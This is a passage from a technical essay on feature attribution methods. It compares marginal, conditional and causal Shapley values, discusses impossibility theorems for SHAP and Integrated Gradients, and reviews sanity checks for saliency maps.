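| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed value of 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Product of marginals | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
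| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Drawing the values separately creates the records (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. This lowers the average prediction from 1/2 to 1/4 and leaves more to divide. Marginal and conditional absence give the same shares here, but for opposite reasons. Under marginal absence, a feature adds something only if it arrives second. Under conditional absence it does so only if it arrives first, because it then reveals the value of the other. (Sarpong and Commey say that the two rules give different Shapley values whenever features are dependent, so this is an exception.)

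### A feature that the function ignores

The two rules give different results for a simpler function, f(x1, x2) = x1. If both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r, someone who knows only x2 should expect x1 to be r · x2.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | r · x2 |
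| Both | x1 | x1 |

Under marginal absence, x2 never adds anything, so its share is 0 and x1 gets the entire output. Under conditional absence, x2 adds r · x2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is r · x2 / 2 and x1 gets the remaining x1 − r · x2 / 2. With r = 0.8, the shares at (1, 1) are 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. At (0, 2) the output is 0, which is the average, yet x1 gets −0.8 and x2 gets 0.8.

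This does not violate the dummy axiom, though it appears to. The axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to the value of any set, and under conditional absence x2 does change the value when it is added first. Sundararajan and Najmi trace the confusion to the presence of two functions, the model f and the value function v. Shapley's axioms constrain the shares given v, while most people who cite the axioms want guarantees about f.

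### The argument that an ignored feature should get zero

The case for marginal absence rests on these premises:

1. An attribution should explain the output of f.
2. If changing a feature's value never changes the output of f, whatever the other features are, the feature contributes nothing to that output.
3. A feature that contributes nothing should get zero.

Conditional absence breaks the third premise whenever a feature that f ignores is informative about one that f uses. Marginal absence can't break it, because changing the value of an ignored feature doesn't change f's output.

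Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, add a causal argument for marginal absence. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To measure the effect of one input under marginal absence, we set it to a value and leave the others as they were, so the others keep their usual distribution. Under conditional absence, we instead select the cases where the input happens to have that value. The other inputs then shift too, and we can no longer tell which input's effect we are measuring. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional absence and used marginal absence as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right, and that attempts to bring SHAP closer to its definition made it worse.

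Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Under conditional absence, the other seven also received shares of the credit. An analyst checking that a model ignores a protected attribute could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Conditional shares can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose f = 100 · x1 + x2 and the records (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 while x1 is 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but lowers the share of x2 from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x2 = 0 occurs only with x1 = 1 in this data, so x2 = 0 implies a high x1, and x2 gets part of the credit for x1's effect.

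Janzing and colleagues' experiments are less persuasive. They fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data and compared both kinds of share with what they took to be the true contribution, each coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal shares were closer. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so treating it as the true contribution assumes that the marginal shares are correct.

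### The argument that impossible inputs should not count

Marginal absence combines values from different records, and some combinations make no sense. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the known value is "never married" and the replacement value for another feature is "husband". Such an input is called off-manifold because realistic data is pictured as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs.

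Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that these inputs make marginal shares unreliable. Training fits a model to realistic data and does little to constrain its outputs on other inputs. A neural network's score for a never-married husband may be close to arbitrary, and no real prediction depends on it, but it is still used to calculate the shares of real people. If an attribution should explain the predictions the model makes in use, it should depend only on inputs that could occur.

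Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional absence on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features copied the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector found all of these outliers. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest shares. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with the least noise and two thirds with the most, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

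I think the detector behaved sensibly, though Frye and colleagues blame uncontrolled behaviour off the data manifold. A record of zeros spliced with a record of ones is an outlier, and the detector scored many such copies as outliers. The explanation then compares an outlier with other outliers, which is a poor way to find out what is unusual about it. This still counts against using marginal absence to explain outliers, but it doesn't show that the model's outputs were meaningless.

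Relying on off-manifold inputs also lets people manipulate explanations, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns, but *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) finds that explanations based on conditional absence can be manipulated too.

### Where the two arguments collide

The claim that f ignores x2 is a claim about every possible input, including those that never occur. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every record, so that r = 1. Then the functions x1, x2 and 2 · x1 − x2 give the same output on all the data. Their shares at (1, 1) are:

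| Function | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 2 · x1 − x2 | (2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Frye and colleagues think an explanation should be the same for models that behave identically on the data, so for them the marginal shares describe only how someone happened to write the formula. A defender of marginal absence will answer that the formula matters once x1 and x2 differ in a record, perhaps because a sensor has failed. Both sides' mathematics is correct, but they disagree about whether to explain the function over all inputs or its behaviour on the inputs it normally gets.

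Conditional absence is harder to compute than marginal absence. Marginal absence needs only a sample of records, while conditional absence needs a distribution for every set of known features. As *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, these distributions are usually unknown. Looking for matching records fails when features are continuous. If no other patient in the data has exactly the same blood pressure, or the same value of any other feature, then knowing any one feature identifies the patient. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same share, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi could produce this result in their diabetes data by adding a little noise. Counting close values as matches helped, but the shares then depended on how close a match had to be.

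To fill in values for absent features, researchers have tried assuming a normal distribution, weighting records by similarity, and training a second model to generate the values. Each method adds its own errors to the explanation, and readers can't tell from the shares credited to each feature what comes from those errors and what comes from the original model.

People may also find simpler rules easier to follow. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version that draws each feature separately as the clearest, although it worsens the problem of unrealistic inputs.

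### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose choosing between marginal and conditional absence based on the application. They recommend marginal absence, which is true to the model, for understanding how a particular model works, and conditional absence, which is true to the data, for learning about the process behind the data.

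In a linear model, conditional absence spreads credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues use the example f = x1 + 2 · x2 + 3 · x3 at (1, 1, 1), with all means 0. The marginal shares are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8 and x1 is independent of both, the conditional shares are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

Their example of when to be true to the model is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their shares. When they replaced the top features one by one with their averages, the predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking. They acknowledge that this result is mathematically expected. The model is linear in the log odds of default, so replacing a feature with its average removes exactly its marginal share.

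For the other purpose, they used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional shares recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal shares did, because a causal gene left out of the model could still get credit through a correlated gene that the model used.

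The same experiment weakens the case for conditional absence, however. Chen and colleagues obtained similar results by keeping marginal absence and replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to understand the data rather than a particular model can switch models in this way.

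"True to the data" also overstates what conditional shares achieve, because they still depend on the model's predictions, and a bad model gives a bad account of the data. Frye and colleagues prove that, in the limit where the model's probabilities are correct, the shares describe how the features predict the outcome. They checked this with a model that uses people's history with ten other drugs to predict whether they have taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional shares, averaged over the dataset.

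Even then, the shares describe prediction rather than causes. A gene with no effect on the drug response gets credit if it is correlated with one that has an effect. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index gets conditional credit although it isn't an input, mainly because it tracks the others. This can reveal that a model has indirect access to an attribute its designers left out, though Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations would do so too. (A later section deals with features that a model uses although they carry no information about the target by themselves.)

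### Changing the input and changing the world

People often call marginal shares "interventional", which can suggest that they predict what would happen if a person changed something about their life. To avoid this misreading, Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for an applicant's real features and the numbers that go into the model, and their argument concerns only the numbers. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* uses the name "marginal" instead for the same reason.

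Suppose every extra 10 thousand of income leads an applicant to miss one payment fewer. Marginal absence covers the case where someone types an income 10 thousand higher into the loan model and changes nothing else, which raises her score by 2 × 10 = 20. If she instead gets a job that pays 10 thousand more, she also misses one payment fewer, and her score rises by 20 + 30 = 50. *Shapley Sets* (2023) calls attributions that ignore such effects between features misleading, especially as a basis for advice, but it also objects that conditional absence can lead to advice to change a feature that has no effect.

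Conditional absence doesn't give the effect of the better job either. It uses the typical number of missed payments among people with the higher income, and that number may be low for other reasons, such as age. A higher score also doesn't mean that the applicant has become more likely to repay, since the model may predict repayment badly.

### Absence under a causal model

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines the value function using interventions in the world. To find the value of a set S of known features, we suppose that someone has set them to their actual values. Setting a feature can change the features it influences, but not its causes. We then average the model's outputs over the resulting distribution of the other features.

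For f = x1, the share of x2 then depends on why x1 and x2 are correlated. If x1 causes x2, or a third factor causes both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and the share is 0. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 moves the average of x1 to r · x2, and the share is r · x2 / 2.

Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye, Feige and Rowat, use conditional absence and always add causes before their effects. If x2 causes x1, x2 is therefore attributed r · x2 instead of half that.

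In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (June 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues objected to both causal and asymmetric Shapley values and proposed DAG-SHAP. They argue that causal Shapley values credit an effect with influence it inherited from its cause. With asymmetric values, they argue, a cause is never added after its effects, so it gets no credit for what it contributes in combination with them.

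DAG-SHAP works on a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It divides the credit among the arrows rather than the features. If x1 causes x2 and the model uses both, the graph has three arrows: from x1 to x2, from x1 to the output, and from x2 to the output. Fixing an arrow sets the value it passes on without setting the others. DAG-SHAP must fix the arrow into x2 before the arrow out of it, but it can fix the arrow from x1 to the output at any point. A feature's share is the total credit of the arrows that leave it.

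For f = x1 at (1, 1) with r = 0.8, the methods give these shares to x1 and x2:

| Method | If x1 causes x2 | If x2 causes x1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Causal Shapley | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Asymmetric Shapley | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| DAG-SHAP | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |

Sun and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that returns the larger of x1 and x2, where x2 is x1 plus a random amount, and both x1 and the random amount lie between 0 and 1. At (1, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), they report causal Shapley values of 3/4 and 5/4, while DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2. They consider the larger share for x1 correct because x1 also acts through x2. But some of that share comes from the starting point. The calculation starts at an output of 0, and when it fixes the arrow from x1 to x2, it sets the random amount to its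 average of 1/2 and credits that 1/2 to x1. If we start from the average output, as their general definition does, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 1/2 and causal Shapley values give 1/4 and 3/4. DAG-SHAP still gives x1 more credit than causal Shapley values do, but it no longer ranks x1 above x2.

They also compare the methods on census data, where DAG-SHAP's average error is 0.12, against 0.21 for causal Shapley values, 0.29 for marginal absence and 0.61 for conditional absence. The errors are distances from a benchmark they built by splitting features into copies with one outgoing arrow each and then applying asymmetric causal Shapley values. The benchmark therefore assumes that credit should follow the arrows. The result shows that DAG-SHAP closely matches its designers' idea of a good attribution, but it gives a critic no reason to accept that idea.

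All of these causal methods need knowledge that isn't in the model or in a table of records. DAG-SHAP requires the complete causal graph and a way to predict how each feature responds when its causes change. Sun and colleagues train a neural network on data to make these predictions, but the graph can't always be inferred from data. Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.8 look exactly the same in the data whether x1 causes x2 or x2 causes x1, yet in the table above DAG-SHAP gives x2 a share of 0 in one case and 0.8 in the other.

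## What an attribution shows about how the model would behave

People tend to conclude from a list of attributions that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, and that the model ignores a feature with a score of zero. Both conclusions are predictions about other inputs, so anyone who can run the model can check them.

A complete attribution method is one whose scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Such a method can give a feature a negative score when raising the feature would raise the output, or a score of zero when the model depends on the feature. Both happen with f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, where the output is 0. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal chance, the outputs there are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64. Since x is the only feature, its score is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, and raising x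 to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. If the baseline is 0 instead, where the output is also 0, x gets a score of zero, although it is the only feature the model uses.

### Reading the sign

The sign can mislead even in a linear model. The formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for independent features implies that a feature's Shapley value changes sign at the feature's average. The loan applicant who earned less than average got −20 for income, though more income would raise her score. Someone who has missed no payments, when the average is one, gets +30 for missed payments, though missing one would lower his score. Few people would misread these two numbers, because they already know what lenders like, but with an unfamiliar feature they have only the sign to go by.

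In a non-linear model, the sign of a Shapley value can depend on other people's data in a way that is harder to correct for. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model x1 − x2² and a person with x2 = 4. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, x2² averages 13, and the Shapley value of x2 is −16 + 13 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The slope with respect to x2 is −8 in both cases, so lowering x2 slightly would raise this person's output.

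*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes pairing each Shapley value with a second number, −1 if the feature should be lowered and +1 if it should be raised. The second number is needed because the Shapley value alone doesn't give the direction of change.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that for a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, no rule for inferring how the model would behave is guaranteed to beat guessing, even if it uses the whole list of scores together with the input and the baseline.

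They treat the problem as a statistical test. First choose an input, a feature and a neighbourhood, such as changes of at most 0.1. Then choose two behaviours to tell apart, for example that the output rises when the feature rises within the neighbourhood, or that it falls. A rule looks at the attributions and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" among all the models for which that is correct. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" among all the models for which that is correct. For any method that is complete and linear,

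specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin that lands on "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so it reaches this limit without using any attributions.

"Linear" here is not the earlier axiom about weighted sums of models. It concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fn(xn)

For such a model, each feature must get the score that its own function would get if it were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes every score:

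ai = fi(xi) − average of fi over the baseline

Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP assign zero attribution to any feature that the model does not use. Conditional SHAP can assign credit to such a feature when features are correlated.

The formula suggests how the proof works. It includes the value of fi at the input and its average over the baseline, but not how fi behaves near the input. We can therefore give the score any value by changing fi outside that neighbourhood.

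For example, two functions can have the same score at x = 1 although one rises there and the other falls. The score here is the function's value at x = 1 minus its average over the baseline points −0.8 and 0.8. The function x² − x rises at x = 1, where its value is 0, and its baseline average is 0.64, so its score is −0.64. The second function equals 1 − x from x = 0.8 upward, so it is also 0 at x = 1 but has slope −1 there. Below 0.8 it follows a less steep line that reaches 1.08 at −0.8. Its baseline values, 1.08 and 0.2, also average 0.64, so it has the same score.

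Any rule must output "rises" with the same probability p for both models, because it gets the same information about both. It is therefore correct for the first model with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the inequality. With several features, we can adjust each fi separately so that the whole list matches.

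The theorem is about what a reader can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem for local fits, which is about how well surrogates fit in different neighbourhoods.

### What the proof needs

Completeness makes the scores depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. The plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness and depends only on the model's behavior very close to the input, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

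Completeness alone would not be enough, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. Without linearity, a complete method could give x1 its slope as a score and assign the remainder to x2, and the score of x1 would still be informative about small changes.

The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood. If we instead explain x² − x at x = 1 with a nearby baseline of 0.95, the score is 0 − (−0.0475) = 0.0475, which has the right sign. With a baseline this close, a complete score for a single feature is the change in the model's output when that feature changes slightly.

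The class of possible models has to include the bent functions. The class of neural networks does, since a network of ReLUs can represent any function made of straight pieces. A model known to be linear can't bend, so dividing a feature's score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average gives the coefficient exactly.

Sensitivity and specificity are measured in the worst case over the whole class of models. Two models with the same attribution but different behavior are enough to establish the limit, even if no training procedure would produce them.

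### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks for which people use attributions. In **recourse**, a person wants to know how to change a feature to get a better result, so the rule has to distinguish a rise in the output from a fall, as above. In **spurious-feature detection**, the rule has to distinguish the hypothesis that the output stays the same however the feature changes within the neighbourhood of the input from the hypothesis that it changes by at least some minimum amount.

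The second task is narrower than its name suggests. Whether a feature is spurious depends on its relationship to the outcome in the world, whereas the test asks only whether the model responds to it. (A later section covers shortcuts in trained image models.)

The same construction makes this test fail. A function that is 0 above x = 0.9, and 0.64 at the two baseline points, −0.8 and 0.8, gets a score of −0.64 at x = 1, although its output doesn't change with x there. We can also give a steep function a score of zero by shifting its outputs at the baseline points.

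### When every score is zero

A single zero may be a coincidence, but a feature can have a SHAP value of zero at every data point while the output clearly depends on it, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their example has data on a ring, and they used a linear program to find suitable outputs. Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages, so they could discard a feature that the model uses.

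A smaller example is easy to check by hand. Suppose the data consists of three equally common records, and the model also returns outputs for three combinations that never occur:

| x1 | x2 | Occurs in the data | Output | Marginal SHAP value of x1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 2 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1 | no | −3 | −5/3 |
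| 2 | 0 | no | 0 | −1/3 |

The first two records differ only in x1, and their outputs differ, so the model must use x1. But x1 gets an attribution of zero in all three real records. The difference is attributed to x2, which gets −1/3 in the first record and 2/3 in the second, although its value is the same in both. Marginal absence causes this because it uses the model's outputs for the impossible combinations, and those outputs happen to cancel the effect of x1.

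Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a positive result about the set of all combinations of values that the features take separately in the data, including combinations that never occur together. A feature's marginal SHAP value is zero at all of these combinations if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on the feature anywhere among them. In the table, the last three rows show that the output depends on x1.

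Shuffling each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values helps avoid discarding a feature that matters. A small average then provably justifies removing the feature, and this also holds for the values KernelSHAP computes, even if they are far from the exact ones. However, the method can also keep a feature that isn't needed. If x1 and x2 are equal in every record, the function 2 · x1 − x2 needs only one of them for real inputs, but both get a non-zero score after shuffling.

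### Very small changes

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the plain gradient correctly predicts whether the model's output will rise or fall, if the change to the input is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model, and a user who sees only the gradient doesn't know the size.

For example, the rippled function from the section on gradients, −x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x), has a slope of +9 at x = 0, but its output falls from 0 to about −0.0105 at x = 0.01. The slope reliably predicts a rise only for steps smaller than about 0.0003. A slope of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. The slope of x² is zero at x = 0, yet the output rises whichever way x moves.

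So the gradient measures how the score responds to tiny changes in the input, but people seeking recourse usually ask about larger ones. For example, an applicant wants to know how another 5 thousand of income would change her score.

### How often the readings fail

One objection to the impossibility theorem is that its worst cases may be rare among trained models, since the functions above were deliberately constructed.

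People sometimes build models to produce misleading attributions. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations look fair. An auditor who relies on a company's attributions therefore has good reason to care how misleading they could be in the worst case. A researcher debugging her own model has less reason to worry about this and needs to know how reliable attributions typically are.

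Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, for models drawn at random from a simple family of polynomials, complete and linear methods give the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, though the proof tacitly assumes that the baseline has a mean of zero. For example, with the baseline used above, the function ax² + bx has a score of 0.36a + b and a slope of 2a + b at x = 1. If a and b are each drawn evenly from the range −1 to 1, the score and slope have opposite signs about 28% of the time. The problem therefore arises even for ordinary parabolas, but a random polynomial is a poor stand-in for a network trained on data.

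In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, which included both tables and images. They compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover because they aren't complete. To find the correct answers for the recourse and spurious-feature tasks, they ran the networks on altered inputs and recorded how the outputs changed.

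The results are ROC curves, which show how much sensitivity rises and specificity falls as a rule gives more "yes" answers. Guessing gives a diagonal line. Sensitivity and specificity are ordinary frequencies here rather than worst cases, so the theorem doesn't imply that the curves will be close to the diagonal, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. This is stronger evidence against the everyday use of these methods than the theorem is. However, the differences between methods are hard to judge without summary numbers.

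### An answer to a different question

A defender of SHAP or Integrated Gradients can again reply that the scores measure contributions, not the effect of changing a feature. Kumar and colleagues suggest reading a set of Shapley values as an answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. On that reading, −0.64 is correct for x² − x, since the output at x = 1 is 0.64 below the baseline average.

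This defence works, but it means giving up both readings from the start of this section. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want this comparison, because there may be no input that has the average output. In our example, the two baseline inputs have outputs of 1.44 and −0.16, and a person may have no reason to wonder why the output isn't their average, 0.64.

Using a desirable outcome as the baseline makes the comparison more natural, but the scores still aren't advice about what to change. Suppose the model is x1 · x2 and we compare an applicant at (0, 0) with a successful applicant at (1, 1). Each feature gets a Shapley value of −1/2, but raising x1 alone to 1 leaves the output at 0 rather than recovering half the difference. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one feature is only one of the contributions that a Shapley value averages.

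### Models with limits on their behaviour

The theorem also allows attributions to be useful when something else is known about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much has to be known. They start with the set of all functions the model might be, given its type and its prediction for one input. An explanation rules out some of these functions, and they call it informative if the remaining ones are less complex as a group, measured by how well the group can fit random labels.

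Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded outputs, because such a function can have any slope at the input and do almost anything elsewhere. Limiting the size of the slopes doesn't help by itself, but gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slopes can change. For example, if the slope changes by at most 2 for each unit of x, a slope of 1 at the input guarantees that raising x by any amount less than 1 will raise the output.

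Marginal SHAP values depend on much more of the function than a gradient does, but Günther and colleagues show that they are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Besides the average output, a SHAP explanation depends only on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep tree can isolate those inputs in very thin slices and have arbitrary outputs everywhere else. SHAP values are also uninformative for sums of one-feature trees, even though they recover each feature's contribution exactly. Knowing exactly what an income of 40 thousand contributed doesn't help predict what 41 thousand would contribute if the tree's output can jump between the two.

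SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth, but only in the weak sense that any reduction in complexity counts. The proof uses only the fact that SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so they reveal that average. Publishing the average alone would be just as informative by this standard. The result therefore doesn't show that individual SHAP values answer questions about recourse, even for shallow trees.

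Günther and colleagues recommend that developers supply extra information with an explanation, such as a guarantee that the model's slopes change slowly or that the explanation stays similar throughout a region around the input. Without such information, they find it hard to imagine current methods satisfying Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by some automated decisions a right to an explanation.

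### Asking the model

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of deciding what you want to know and testing it by running the model on suitable inputs. To find out whether another 5 thousand of income would raise an applicant's score, you can enter the higher income and compare the two outputs. To find out whether the newsgroup classifier depends on the word "Posting", as LIME suggested, you can delete the word and see whether the label changes. They find that once you have defined a task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

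To answer a question about a whole neighbourhood of inputs, we can run the model on randomly chosen changes. If 5% of the possible changes would reveal that the output depends on a feature, the probability that n random tries all miss this is 0.95ⁿ, which is just under 5% for 59 tries. KernelSHAP also runs the model on many altered inputs, so querying the model directly need not require more computation.

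Querying the model can also show that an applicant has more than one way to get a better result. Suppose a model accepts anyone with x below −1 or above 1, and applicants can change x by at most 1.2. Someone at −0.5 has to lower x, someone at 0.5 has to raise it, and someone at 0 can do either. An attribution score that gives the right direction must be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5. Between those points, any such score must either jump from negative to positive, so that two nearly identical applicants get opposite advice, or pass through zero, where it gives no advice. Querying the model at −1.1 and 1.1, however, would find both options for the applicant at 0.

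With this approach, random tries can miss a response confined to a very small part of the neighbourhood, and the number of combinations grows quickly when several features have to change together. It also requires knowing what to test. Someone who suspects a fault but doesn't know which of 10,000 words is responsible can't delete them in every combination. An attribution can still suggest which words to test, as LIME did with "Posting", and a few runs of the model can then check the suggestion.

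## Tests of whether an attribution is faithful to the model

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model does. Deleting the word "Posting" from a newsgroup post and seeing whether the classifier's label changes tests one score in one attribution. To judge whether a method is reliable in general, researchers need to test whole lists of scores over many inputs.

Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how sensible an attribution looks to a person. LIME's list of "Posting", "Host" and "Re" was implausible as an account of how to recognise an atheist, but it was faithful to a bad classifier. An attribution can also be plausible without being faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to any classifier.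 Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edges. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map can easily take it as evidence that the network used the bird.

Some studies measure both properties. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) applied explanation methods to three networks that detect breast cancer tissue in small image patches. One measure was the overlap between the region a method highlighted and the region pathologists had marked, divided by the total area the two regions covered. On the most accurate network, GradCAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately) scored 0.52, an averaged version of LIME scored 0.49 and SHAP scored 0.46. These scores measure how plausible the explanations are to an expert. If a network had learned to recognise tumours from a quirk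 of the staining, a faithful map would highlight the stain and score badly.

da Silva argues that the networks had learned the right features, because overlap rose with a network's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations of method and network. But there were only three networks, so accuracy took only three values, and that is thin evidence for a trend.

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by choosing something that should happen if an attribution is faithful and checking whether it does. They can't compare the attribution with a correct one because nobody has the correct one for a trained network, partly because nobody can tell what the network does by inspecting it. Knowing the formula wouldn't be enough either, since even the product x1 · x2 has several attributions that are correct for different questions.

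### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, until all the weights were random. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Then they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks do no better than guessing on new images, so they can't have learned what a 3 looks like.

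The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which removes negative signals during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps did not change no matter how much of the network was randomized. When the labels were shuffled, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails can't help debug a model.

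Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of the network were scrambled. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high for the absolute values of the scores, but fell to about zero almost at once for the signed scores.

Multiplying by the input produces this pattern. Suppose a fifth of a picture's pixels are white (1) and the rest black (0), and two networks have unrelated gradients, equally likely to be positive or negative at any pixel. Gradient × input is zero at every black pixel in both maps. If we rank the pixels by absolute value, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.98, because both place all the white pixels above all the black ones. If we keep the signs, the correlation is zero on average. Adebayo and colleagues similarly multiplied a fixed input by random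 vectors and found that the input dominated the result.

So a map of only the magnitudes of these scores mostly reproduces the input. This is at least as much a fault in how people display the scores as in the scores themselves.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that an attribution is faithful to the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would also pass.

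### Does a failure show that the method is at fault?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the experiment. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network may well do the same because there is nothing else to respond to. The saliency maps for the two networks could therefore agree and both be correct.

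They therefore designed tasks on which a trained and a random network should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete pictures. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digit pictures, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. In all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained network differed clearly from those of a random one. In the two tasks with several objects, the trained network's maps also highlighted the object that mattered.

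This shows that the output of guided backpropagation depends on the network in at least some cases. It does not overturn the original result for ordinary photographs, where people mostly use the method. The evidence also consists of example maps that the reader compares by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues warned against.

The result of a sanity check depends on the network as well as the images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) compares several object detectors using a variant of guided backpropagation and reports that one of them fails the test.

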